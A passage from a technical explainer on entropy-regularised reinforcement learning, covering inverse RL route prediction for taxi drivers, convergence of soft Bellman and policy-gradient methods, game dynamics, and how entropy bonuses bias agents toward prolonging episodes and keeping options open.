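Levine removes the optimism by considering only path distributions that keep the environment's true transition probabilities, and selecting the one closest in KL divergence to the distribution given by Bayes' rule. The transition probabilities then cancel, leaving expected reward plus action entropy, and the Bellman equation has the plain average E[V(s′)] again. The agent accepts the bet 1.8 per cent of the time. Levine calls this departure from simple conditioning "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", but shows that it is a standard kind of approximate inference. It imposes the same restriction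 as causal entropy, that the agent can choose its actions but cannot influence chance.

### Predicting taxi drivers

In the best-known test of these models on people, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. They represented the roads as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and described routes by 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

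| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90 per cent of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under that softmax model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The road network is deterministic, so the experiment could not distinguish causal entropy from path entropy. It does compare two ways of modelling randomness, maximum entropy over paths and the softmax rule of Boltzmann exploration, which is the third model in the table. The softmax rule ignores the randomness of later choices. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The softmax rule splits the drivers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route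 gets half of them and the other two get a quarter each. Maximum entropy over paths gives each route a third.

Maximum entropy gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log probability than the simpler softmax did (−6.85 against −7.91). It also predicted more of the distance they drove, but only by 1.5 percentage points, compared with a 6.4-point gain over assuming drivers take the fastest route. Most of that 6.4-point gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences.

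The model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* did better, with a richer set of features and four-fifths of the trips for training. Given the destination, it correctly predicted 93.2 per cent of 55,725 decisions at intersections, or 91.0 per cent without information about the time or traffic. Random guessing was right 46.4 per cent of the time, and the best model based on how often drivers had previously made each turn was right 86.2 per cent of the time. Ziebart and colleagues' model also predicted 82.6 per cent of route distance, against 72.5 per cent for the fastest route.

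Its advantage was less clear when it had to predict an unknown destination. After a tenth of the trip, its average error was 6.7 kilometres, a kilometre less than that of Predestination, an earlier system. But after 60 per cent of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extended this family of methods to routes worldwide. It reports that route accuracy improved by 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers.

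### Are people noisily rational?

Researchers also use the softmax to model human choice in general, under the name "Boltzmann rationality" or "noisy rationality". *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The usual version has one fixed parameter, an inverse temperature, for how consistently people choose the better option, and it treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise.

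The approximation can be good. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalysed laboratory experiments in which people had to combine prior odds with new data. A softmax-type model fitted their decisions well and predicted how their behaviour changed when the design changed. However, the errors were partly systematic. In one online experiment with 30 people, the analysis found that 62 per cent gave too much weight to the prior odds and the other 38 per cent gave too much to the data.

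A model that treats each choice as an independent random draw handles repeated errors poorly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) puts the randomness over whole policies instead. Under this model, a person who errs in a particular way now will probably do so again. The model adapts to a person's habits using their actions within a single episode. It predicted behaviour as well as models that imitate large amounts of human data, while using far less human data.

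It is also doubtful that a single noise level fits different tasks. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2024) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games and found that explaining people's departures from rational play required accounting for the game's context.

### A random model of an agent that may not value randomness

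Ziebart's principle requires only that a random policy be the best guess about what an agent will do, not that the agent itself value being random. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) aims to match the purposeful part of behaviour while otherwise being "as uncertain as possible". Gleave and Toyer likewise treat the entropy bonus as a way to model a person's suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

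Ziebart and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness in the taxi drivers' routes to influences that their model does not observe. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six different conditions. No more than eight students preferred the same route under any condition, and 15 of the 21 switched routes when the conditions changed. If a student takes another road because of snow, a model without weather data represents that change as randomness.

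The agents in the simulated chase had no preference for randomness. Each followed an optimal policy for a planning horizon that Ziebart and colleagues drew at random, and the maximum causal entropy model still predicted their behaviour better than the model it was compared with.

In some cases, behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which of the two claims is true. Suppose each action carries a small extra reward that the driver sees just before choosing but the researcher never sees. If these extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale α, then a driver who only maximises reward will appear to the researcher to follow the softmax exactly. The average value of the best available option is the log-sum-exp, so the driver's values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The driver will also prefer junctions with more onward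 routes, because having more routes makes it more likely that at least one carries a large extra reward.

Some economists model people as randomising on purpose. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015) studies agents that maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear function of their choice probabilities, such as an entropy bonus. It shows that such preferences can also represent a kind of aversion to ambiguity, so this objective need not describe a taste for randomness.

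*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) derives a prediction from another model of deliberate randomisation. If people mix options because the options complement one another, adding an item to a menu will sometimes make them more likely to choose an item that was already there. This cannot happen in models where people simply have fluctuating tastes, or in a softmax over fixed values, where a new option always takes some probability from each of the others. Evidence of this pattern would therefore support deliberate randomisation but count against the Shannon entropy bonus as the explanation for it.

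Removing the hidden influences would be a more direct test. A driver responding to them would then settle on one route, while an agent with entropy in its objective would keep varying its route even if this reduced its reward somewhat.

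## Does learning settle on a stable policy?

An agent with entropy in its objective keeps varying its behaviour, but its action probabilities can still be fixed. Stability can therefore mean that the learning algorithm's policy converges, so that more training no longer changes these probabilities, or that the agent does the same thing whenever it returns to the same situation.

A softmax policy can converge even though the agent's actions keep varying. At α = 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 takes the better one with probability 0.731. In 1,000 choices after training, it would take that action 731 times, give or take 14. This frequency would stay steady, but the agent would keep switching actions between one choice and the next 39 per cent of the time. Convergence also doesn't make a policy useful. In SimpleChain at α = 0.1, the policy converges to one that avoids the exit.

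### Why there is only one solution

Geist and colleagues' proof that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution relies on each update shrinking the gap between two guesses by a factor of γ. The shrinking follows from a property of log-sum-exp. Suppose two lists of action values, x and y, differ by at most d in every entry. Every xᵢ is then at most yᵢ + d, so

α ln Σ exp(xᵢ/α) ≤ α ln Σ exp((yᵢ + d)/α) = α ln Σ exp(yᵢ/α) + d

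Swapping x and y gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two results also differ by at most d. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) give essentially this proof for "mellowmax", which averages the exponentials instead of adding them.

The soft Bellman equation applies log-sum-exp to r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. If two guesses at the state values differ by at most d, their averages over the next state also differ by at most d, and the discount reduces this to γd. The rewards are the same for both guesses, so they cancel. An update that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. It can't have two solutions, because it would have to leave both unchanged while also bringing them closer together.

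Value iteration repeats this update, and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿ times the original. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

The policy converges along with the action values, but at low temperatures small errors in the values can change the policy much more. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) shows that an error of at most d in the action values changes the probability of any set of actions by at most d/α, where α is the temperature. If the values are accurate to within 0.01, the probabilities are accurate to within 10 percentage points at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.001 the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

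### A softmax policy that never settles

The contraction proof works only if the values include entropy. An agent could instead act according to the softmax but value each state at the plain average, Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a), a rule Asadi and Littman call the Boltzmann operator.

At α = 1, two actions worth 2 and 0 have an average value of 1.76 under the softmax. If the better action's value rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86, because the agent also takes that action more often. Log-sum-exp, which adds entropy to this average, rises by only 0.92 because the more lopsided choice has 0.17 nats less entropy. With a discount factor of 0.98, the rise in the average is still greater than 1, so updating with the average is not a contraction.

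Asadi and Littman constructed an MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 in which the averaging rule has two solutions over a range of temperatures. They ran SARSA, which updates each action's value using the value of the next action the agent takes, at a temperature of about 0.06. The estimates never settled, because noise in the updates kept moving them between the two solutions. With mellowmax in place of the average, there was one solution, and value iteration converged to it quickly.

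The averaging rule also describes an actor-critic algorithm that uses entropy only in the policy update, if the actor adjusts fully to each new critic. The critic then estimates plain reward under a softmax policy. Such an algorithm may work well, as it did for Yu and colleagues on SimpleChain, but the contraction proof doesn't cover it.

### How entropy speeds up policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, in the direction that most increases the objective. The objective is generally not concave in these parameters, which makes it harder to prove that the learner reaches the best policy.

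Consider again two actions worth 1 and 0. Let θ be the log-odds of the better action, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Without entropy, the gradient is p(1 − p). This vanishes as p approaches 1, so the agent learns more and more slowly, and the probability of the worse action falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. With entropy, the gradient is

p(1 − p)(1 − αθ)

and learning stops at θ = 1/α, which is the softmax policy. Since p is below 1 there, the factor p(1 − p) doesn't vanish. Near the end of training, the distance to the softmax policy shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of time.

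Mei and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020 for finite MDPs, with one parameter for each state-action pair. According to *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026), the gap to the best achievable value shrinks like 1/t without entropy and like e^(−Ct) with it, for some constant C. Researchers call the second rate "linear", although it is geometric. Cutting the gap tenfold multiplies the total time by ten at the 1/t rate, but adds a fixed amount of time at the geometric rate.

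However, C can be tiny. The rate that Mei and colleagues guarantee is proportional to the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives any action during training. In the two-action example, the distance to the softmax policy eventually halves every 3.5 units of time at α = 1, but only every 150,000 at α = 0.1. For plain softmax policy gradients, Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound by Li and colleagues in which the constants grow exponentially with the number of states and the horizon.

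The natural policy gradient reduces this problem by correcting for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In the example, the correction divides the gradient by p(1 − p), leaving 1 − αθ. At α = 0.1, the distance to the optimum then halves every 6.9 units of time. Cen, Cheng and colleagues proved fast convergence for this method with entropy regularisation. Chen and colleagues report that Cayci, He and Srikant then proved geometric convergence for policies that use a fixed set of features instead of a separate parameter for every state and action.

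### Continuous actions and learned critics

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend geometric convergence beyond finite MDPs, under strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues allow continuous states and actions, with a softmax policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features. They assume exact gradients, continuous training time, and features that can represent the soft action values of every policy exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state.

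The proof must show that the rate does not shrink to zero as the policy changes. For suitable features, the KL penalty grows without limit as the parameters grow, which keeps the parameters in a bounded region. The penalty grows this way for trigonometric features, but not for the piecewise-linear "hat" functions that engineers often use.

Wasserstein methods treat actions as particles that drift towards better values while noise spreads them out. Šiška and Zhang argue that such a method converges geometrically with finitely many states and continuous actions, but they assume that its equations have a well-behaved solution. In *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gao and Li (2026) prove that their version of the equations is well-posed and obtain geometric convergence for general state spaces.

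These proofs assume exact knowledge of the current policy's values. An actor-critic algorithm has to estimate them while the policy is changing, and *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (2025) found it crucial that the actor and critic learn on separate timescales. Zorba and colleagues analyse this in discrete steps, for a critic that is a weighted sum of features and can represent the true values. If h is the critic's step size and λ the actor's, then after n updates the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

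1/√(nh) + λ/h

More training shrinks only the first term, so the actor's steps must be small compared with the critic's.

The bound applies only if the policy and the critic stay bounded. With finitely many actions, a small enough critic step size ensures this. With continuous actions and one critic step per policy update, Zorba and colleagues prove it only when the discount factor γ is very low. Even with the best possible features, their condition fails once γ exceeds about 0.11, and most applications use 0.9 or 0.99. For higher discount factors, they let the number of critic steps per policy update grow logarithmically with the number of updates so far. If it grows linearly instead, they obtain geometric convergence, under a further assumption about how evenly policies visit the states.

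Zorba and colleagues use linear features because deep networks are too hard to analyse. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) comes closer to neural networks by studying a limit in which a probability distribution over parameters replaces a finite list of them. Under certain conditions, soft Q-learning in this limit converges geometrically to a single solution, though this may differ somewhat from the true soft values. None of these theorems covers SAC as people normally run it, with finite deep networks, sampled data and a temperature that changes during training.

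### When the agent's preferences change over time

The contraction proof also depends on ordinary discounting, in which each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ. With any other schedule, the plan that looks best now may not look best later. We can then look for an equilibrium, a policy the agent never has a reason to depart from at the current step if it expects to follow the policy afterwards.

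Cao and Wang give an example in which such an equilibrium exists but learning doesn't reach it. An agent receives a penalty of 2 for every step it spends in a state, and an extra penalty of 4 for leaving for good. The next step counts half as much as the present one, and after that the weights fall by only about 1 per cent a step. Leaving now gives a total penalty of 6. Waiting one step and then leaving gives 2 + ½ × 6 = 5, so the agent always prefers leaving one step later to leaving now.

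The algorithm calculates the current policy's cost from the next step on, replaces the policy with a softmax over the resulting values, and repeats. If the current policy leaves promptly, waiting has a low cost, and the new policy leaves with an average probability of 0.01. Under that policy the agent would probably stay for a long time, which raises the cost of waiting so much that the next policy leaves with probability 0.9998. Learning therefore never settles, and the algorithm alternates forever between these two policies, although each on its own would produce something close to a habit.

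The example has exactly one equilibrium, in which the agent leaves with an average probability of about 0.49, but the updates push the policy away from it. Cao and Wang prove that with strong enough discounting, the same algorithm converges geometrically and the equilibrium is unique.

### Which optimal policy survives as the temperature falls?

Müller and Cayci showed that, with plain entropy regularisation in a finite MDP, the optimal policy converges to the reward-optimal policy with the most discounted entropy as the regularisation weight goes to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, with KL regularisation, the limit is the reward-optimal policy with the smallest discounted divergence from the default, provided that at least one reward-optimal policy has a finite divergence.

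With continuous states or actions, the values still converge, but it is unclear whether the policies do. Under the assumptions of Jhaveri and colleagues, the error in the values shrinks roughly in proportion to the temperature. As with tied actions in a finite MDP, the softmax divides this error by the temperature, so the error's effect on the policy may never disappear. Their solution, using separate temperatures for values and actions, works here too.

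Which optimal policy the agent learns can matter a great deal. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, one action gives a certain return of 2, and another gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both are optimal because they have the same average return, but a cautious user would prefer the first. The ordinary method reached different distributions of returns in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so even rounding errors could affect how risky the final policy was. With separate temperatures, the estimates came close to the intended distribution at both precisions.

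### Two learners playing matching pennies

In a game, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so learning may never settle even under ordinary discounting. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone, is for each to show heads with probability 1/2.

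Let p be the probability that Row shows heads and q the probability that Column does. Suppose each player shifts the log-odds of heads at a rate equal to the current advantage of heads over tails:

d/dt ln( p/(1 − p) ) = 2(2q − 1)

d/dt ln( q/(1 − q) ) = −2(2p − 1)

If Column favours heads, Row shifts towards heads to match. Column then shifts towards tails, Row follows, and so on. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes under these equations. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium circle it for ever. If they learn in finite steps instead of continuously, the product falls and they spiral outwards.

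An entropy bonus adds −α ln( p/(1 − p) ) to the first equation and −α ln( q/(1 − q) ) to the second. Both terms pull the players towards an even choice. The product now rises until it reaches 1/16, and the players spiral in to the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 6.3 units of time, and at α = 0.1 the distance from it shrinks by 47 per cent in each cycle.

Even with the entropy term, learning can fail to converge if the steps are too large. If both players update at once with step size η, their policies spiral inwards near the equilibrium only when η is below 2α/(1 + α²), or about 0.2 at α = 0.1. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) describes updates based on a prediction of the opponent's next move. These updates allow step sizes that depend on the size of the payoffs and don't have to shrink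 with the temperature. In any two-player zero-sum matrix game, the policies then converge geometrically, at a rate that hardly depends on the number of actions.

Two entropy-regularised learners playing against each other converge to the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to allow for players with imperfect knowledge of the payoffs. In this equilibrium, each player follows a softmax over its expected payoffs given the other's policy. In matching pennies, both players choose evenly between heads and tails at every temperature, which matches the Nash equilibrium only because the game is symmetric. If Row wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, both players show heads a third of the time at the Nash equilibrium, and the quantal response equilibrium approaches this as the temperature falls.

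| Temperature α | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Total the players could gain by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.472 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The method of Cen and colleagues reduces the total in the last column to less than a small number ε by using a low temperature and taking a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. The policies settle, but play stays random. Even players who cared only about reward would have to randomise in this game, because an opponent could exploit any predictable pattern.

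### Learning from payoffs alone

The results for games concern last-iterate convergence, meaning that the players' current policies converge. Many older guarantees apply only to the average of all past policies. In matching pennies without entropy regularisation, that average approaches equal probabilities of heads and tails, but the players' current policies keep cycling.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the entropy-regularised approach to many players who interact in pairs and whose payoffs sum to zero. The number of steps again grows roughly as 1/ε. But the game must have a fixed length, and every player must know the rewards and transition probabilities and see everyone's current policy. In the discounted version with no fixed end, finding an equilibrium whose policies don't change over time is computationally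 hard in general.

Learning is much slower when players see only their own payoffs. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, in matrix games, players who learn independently can't be sure of closing the gap faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. Its own algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) obtains the same rate for two-player games with many states, improving on a previous rate, under the same conditions, of slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Halving the gap now takes about 16 times as many rounds, instead of more than 500. But Zhang's proof assumes that the players can reach every state from every other in a bounded expected time, whatever they do, which rules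 out games with absorbing states.

Both algorithms replace Shannon entropy with a log barrier, the sum of ln π(a) over all actions. A player who sees only the payoff of the action taken must divide it by that action's probability to get an unbiased estimate, so estimates for rare actions are very noisy. The log barrier keeps bad actions from becoming so rare. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and a regularisation weight of 0.1, the worse action keeps a probability of 9 per cent, compared with 0.005 per cent under Shannon entropy. Zhang lowers the weight as the value estimates improve, so the players approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

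## When does an entropy bonus make an agent keep its options open?

An agent whose return includes an entropy bonus can prefer one state to another even if neither leads to any reward. In the simplest case, this preference depends only on how many different action sequences the agent could still carry out from each state.

### Counting action sequences

Suppose that nothing gives a reward, there is no discounting, every action has a certain result, and the agent has n steps left. Let Nₙ(s) be the number of different sequences of n actions that the agent could take from state s. The soft value of the state is then

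Vₙ(s) = α ln Nₙ(s)

To see why, work backwards from the end. With no steps left, the only sequence is the empty one, and the value is α ln 1 = 0. With n steps left, the soft Bellman equation gives

Vₙ(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( Vₙ₋₁(s′)/α ) = α ln Σₐ Nₙ₋₁(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The last sum adds up the sequences that begin with each action, so it equals Nₙ(s).

The softmax policy therefore takes each action with probability proportional to the number of sequences that begin with it. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and then press a button three times. The left room has two buttons and the right room has four, so there are 8 sequences on the left and 64 on the right. The agent goes right with probability 64/72, or 89 per cent, and then presses buttons at random. Choosing the room by coin toss would make the first step more random but reduce the entropy of the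 whole path from ln 72 = 4.28 nats to 3.81. With ten presses instead of three, the agent goes right 99.9 per cent of the time. The temperature has no effect here because there is no reward to weigh against the entropy.

The number of possible action sequences over all the remaining steps matters, not the number of actions available at once. A room that offers ten buttons for the first press and only one for each later press allows 10 sequences of three presses, while a room that always offers two buttons allows 8. With four presses remaining, the first room still allows 10 sequences, but the second allows 16.

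When there are rewards too, a path's probability is proportional to exp(R/α), where R is its total reward. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) proves this by multiplying the softmax probabilities along the path, so that the values of the intermediate states cancel. N paths that each earn R therefore have the same combined weight as a single path that earns R + α ln N. At α = 0.1, a thousand times as many paths make up for a loss of 0.69 in reward.

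Discounting and chance both change the count, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a recursion that covers both. With a discount factor γ, we raise each successor's count to the power γ before adding the counts, so later choices matter less. In the example with ten buttons once or two buttons for ever, the two-button room has the higher value only if γ is above 0.70.

If an action can lead to several states, we take the geometric mean of their sequence counts, weighted by probability. Suppose pulling a lever leads with equal probability to a state with 100 sequences or a state with one. If the objective contains only action entropy and there is no discounting, pulling the lever is worth as much as certain access to 10 sequences, although the arithmetic mean is 50.5. The agent is therefore cautious about gambles that might leave it with no choices.

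### Stopping for a reward or continuing for nothing

Now suppose the agent must choose once between stopping and continuing. Stopping pays a reward r and ends everything. Continuing pays nothing, but from the next step onwards the agent can choose among four actions at every step, for ever. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a fair choice among four actions adds 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 a step, and the discounted total from the next step is

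0.99 × 0.139 / (1 − 0.99) = 13.7

The agent therefore favours stopping only if r is greater than 13.7. At r = 13 it stops with probability 0.0007, and at r = 14 with probability 0.94. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would stop for any positive r.

If stopping for r = 13 instead remains possible at every later step, alongside the four other actions, the agent stops with probability 0.00018 per step and continues for about 5,700 steps on average.

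The threshold depends strongly on the horizon and the temperature, and less on the number of actions.

| Temperature α | Discount factor γ | Actions per step after continuing | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 4 | 13.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 4 | 138.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The example assumes that there is no entropy after stopping. This is true in the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues because an absorbing state such as death offers only one action, "stay", and so has a value of zero. SAC's code makes the same assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the whole future term of the critic's target, including entropy, by 1 − d, where d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The multi-step version that Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) study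 in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* adds an entropy bonus at every visited state, but uses only the immediate reward when the next state is terminal.

Yu and colleagues call the resulting distortion "reward inflation" and observed it in a simulated two-legged robot. The robot could earn a total reward of 300 for walking to a distant goal, while falling gave a reward of −100 and ended the episode. They trained it with SAC from an initial temperature of 1. At one stage, it did the splits and stayed on the ground, so most episodes lasted the full 1,600 steps and it collected an entropy bonus at every step. The bonus faded after about 1.2 million training steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

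The entropy reward probably caused the delay. The penalty for falling also gave the robot a reason to stay where it was, but variants of SAC that removed entropy from the return, or subtracted its running average, faced the same penalty and soon stopped doing so.

Reward inflation occurs only when an episode can truly end. When a time limit interrupts training, Yu and colleagues let the value estimate continue past the interruption, so the agent loses no future entropy bonus. They also changed SimpleChain, their row of five squares, so that reaching the last square no longer ended the episode. SAC and the two variants then learned to spend 47 of their 50 steps there, the most possible.

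### Absolute and relative entropy

The stopping example has a different answer if we replace the entropy bonus with KL regularisation towards a uniform default policy. The soft value then has the default π₀ inside the logarithm, as in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019):

V(s) = α ln Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/α )

After the agent continues, the default gives each of the four actions a probability of ¼, and no action earns a reward. If this situation has value v, each action is worth γv, and averaging them inside the logarithm gives v = γv. Since γ is below 1, v must be zero. Continuing is therefore worth nothing, and any positive r favours stopping. The agent stops 73 per cent of the time with r = 0.1 and 99.995 per cent of the time with r = 1, whereas the agent with the ordinary entropy bonus practically never stops at r = 1.

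The difference comes from the baseline. A uniform default over the available actions cancels the advantage of having many of them, as it did for the button panels, because the KL term is

−D(π‖π₀) = H(π(·|s)) − ln|A(s)|

where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s. H is the absolute entropy of the agent's choice, and the KL divergence is its relative entropy.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trace the difference to the recursion that counts sequences. With absolute entropy, each available action has a weight of 1, so the weights in a state add up to the number of actions. With relative entropy, the weights are the default probabilities, which add up to 1 in every state, so the count can't grow with the number of actions.

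Without external reward, the best relative score is zero in every state, and an agent can reach it by always choosing actions uniformly at random, so it is indifferent between living and dying. In a grid-world simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent with this objective died very quickly.

Some KL penalties keep the preference. Suppose the default policy spreads its probability over the same four actions in all states, even after the agent has stopped and can only do nothing. Doing nothing then departs from the default by ln 4 nats at every step forever, for a total penalty of 13.7. Stopping is worth r − 13.7 and continuing is worth zero, so the threshold is again 13.7. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that such a default gives an objective equivalent to theirs, but they doubt that a default policy should include actions the agent cannot take.

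The same point matters when a program uses the same list of actions in every state. Absolute entropy and the KL penalty then differ by a constant, α ln|A| per step. This constant does not change the best policy if the episode never ends. But if the agent can end the episode and the code gives no bonus afterwards, the constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

Economists have studied objectives that lie between the two. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, model a person who values each set of options by its expected utility plus

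H − κ ln n

where n is the number of options and κ is the person's "choice aversion". Setting κ to 0 gives absolute entropy, and setting it to 1 gives relative entropy. In the stopping example, continuing is worth (1 − κ) × 13.7, which is 6.9 at κ = 0.5. Above κ = 1, the agent would give up some reward to avoid having to choose.

They illustrate this with a student who can start work, which leads to one later job, or attend college, which leads to a choice of two. Suppose all three jobs are equally good, college and work are equally pleasant, and the discount factor is 0.9. The student attends college with probability 0.65 at κ = 0, 0.50 at κ = 1 and 0.35 at κ = 2.

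At κ = 0, adding an option makes a menu more valuable, however bad the option is. At κ = 1, it does so only if the person would choose the new option more often than someone picking uniformly at random would. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this second case as reflecting the attention needed to avoid choosing worse items by mistake.

A KL-regularised agent can therefore still prefer states with many options if some of those options lead to high reward. An agent that only maximises reward may do so too, which is the case that theorems about power-seeking address. The uniform KL penalty removes only the extra value that absolute entropy gives to options regardless of their reward.

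### Does the agent postpone its decisions?

An entropy bonus can make an agent take irreversible choices early instead of keeping its options open. Suppose the agent must pick one of two equally good prizes, which will arrive in ten steps, and it can pick either now or when they arrive. Picking each prize with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, choosing now adds 0.69α to the agent's value, while choosing in ten steps adds only 0.24α. The agent therefore favours choosing now, although this closes off one of the prizes.

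Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove more generally that, all else equal, an agent with κ = 0 always prefers to make a given choice early, while an agent with κ of at least 1 prefers to make it late or is indifferent. An impatient agent wants to choose sooner when κ = 0, because the act of choosing is itself a benefit, and later when κ is above 1, because choosing then carries a penalty.

The agent therefore prefers situations in which it will have many choices to make. It has no reason to delay a particular choice unless making it would reduce the number of later choices or waiting would bring useful information about rewards.

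### Copies of the same action

The path-count formula counts action sequences, whether or not their results differ. If all four buttons in the stopping example do nothing, continuing is still worth 13.7, so an agent could turn down a reward of 13 to press disconnected buttons forever. With 40 disconnected buttons, continuing would be worth 36.5.

Adding a copy of an action always raises a state's soft value under absolute entropy and makes the result of that action more likely. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Maximising action entropy at that step gives each action a probability of one third, so the agent reaches that shared state two thirds of the time. In general, k copies of an action have the same combined weight as a single action with α ln k more reward.

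Baram and colleagues propose replacing action entropy with the entropy of the next state. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, this means replacing −ln π(a|s) with minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state as a. In the example, the agent then reaches each of the two next states half the time, however it divides its choices between the duplicates. Their method was effective in a four-room maze where the agent started in the bottom right corner and the goal was in the top left, even though the action list contained many copies of "right".

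The same distortion can arise when several sequences of actions lead to the same result. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that builds small molecules by adding fragments one at a time. The program can build one of three molecules in two different orders and each of the others in only one. If the three molecules are equally good, the soft-optimal policy produces the molecule with two orders half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

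The effect can be much larger for objects that take more steps to build. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths leading to their end states. A maximum-entropy agent therefore tends to produce these end states exponentially more often than their rewards justify.

Deleu and colleagues correct for this by changing the reward. For each state, they choose a probability distribution over the states that could have come just before it. At each step, they add α times the logarithm of the probability assigned to the state the agent just left. The molecule with two orders of assembly has two possible predecessors. If each has a probability of ½, each path loses α ln 2 of reward, and all three molecules become equally likely. Deleu and colleagues prove that the correction works for any problem of this kind with deterministic actions, a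 limited number of steps and no discounting. An objective that counts distinct outcomes directly, such as empowerment, also avoids the problem.

The value of continuing also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the agent in the stopping example chooses among the four actions twice as often, and we adjust γ so that the discount over any period of time stays the same. Continuing is then worth 27.5, because the agent makes about twice as many random choices in the same time.

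### Continuous actions can reverse the preference

The entropy of a choice from a finite list is never negative, so continuing can never be worth less than zero in the stopping example. This is not true of continuous actions. A uniform density on an interval of width w has a height of 1/w, so its entropy is

−ln(1/w) = ln w

which is negative when w is below 1. No density on the interval has a higher entropy.

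Suppose that at every step after continuing, the agent chooses a steering angle from a range half a turn wide. If we measure the angle in turns, the entropy is at most ln 0.5 = −0.69, and continuing is worth −6.9. The agent now favours stopping even if stopping reduces its reward by up to 6.9. If we measure the angle in degrees, the range is 180 wide, the maximum entropy is 5.19 and continuing is worth 51.4.

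Changing the units adds the same constant to the entropy at every step, so it affects behaviour when the agent can influence the number of steps. KL regularisation avoids this problem because changing the units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

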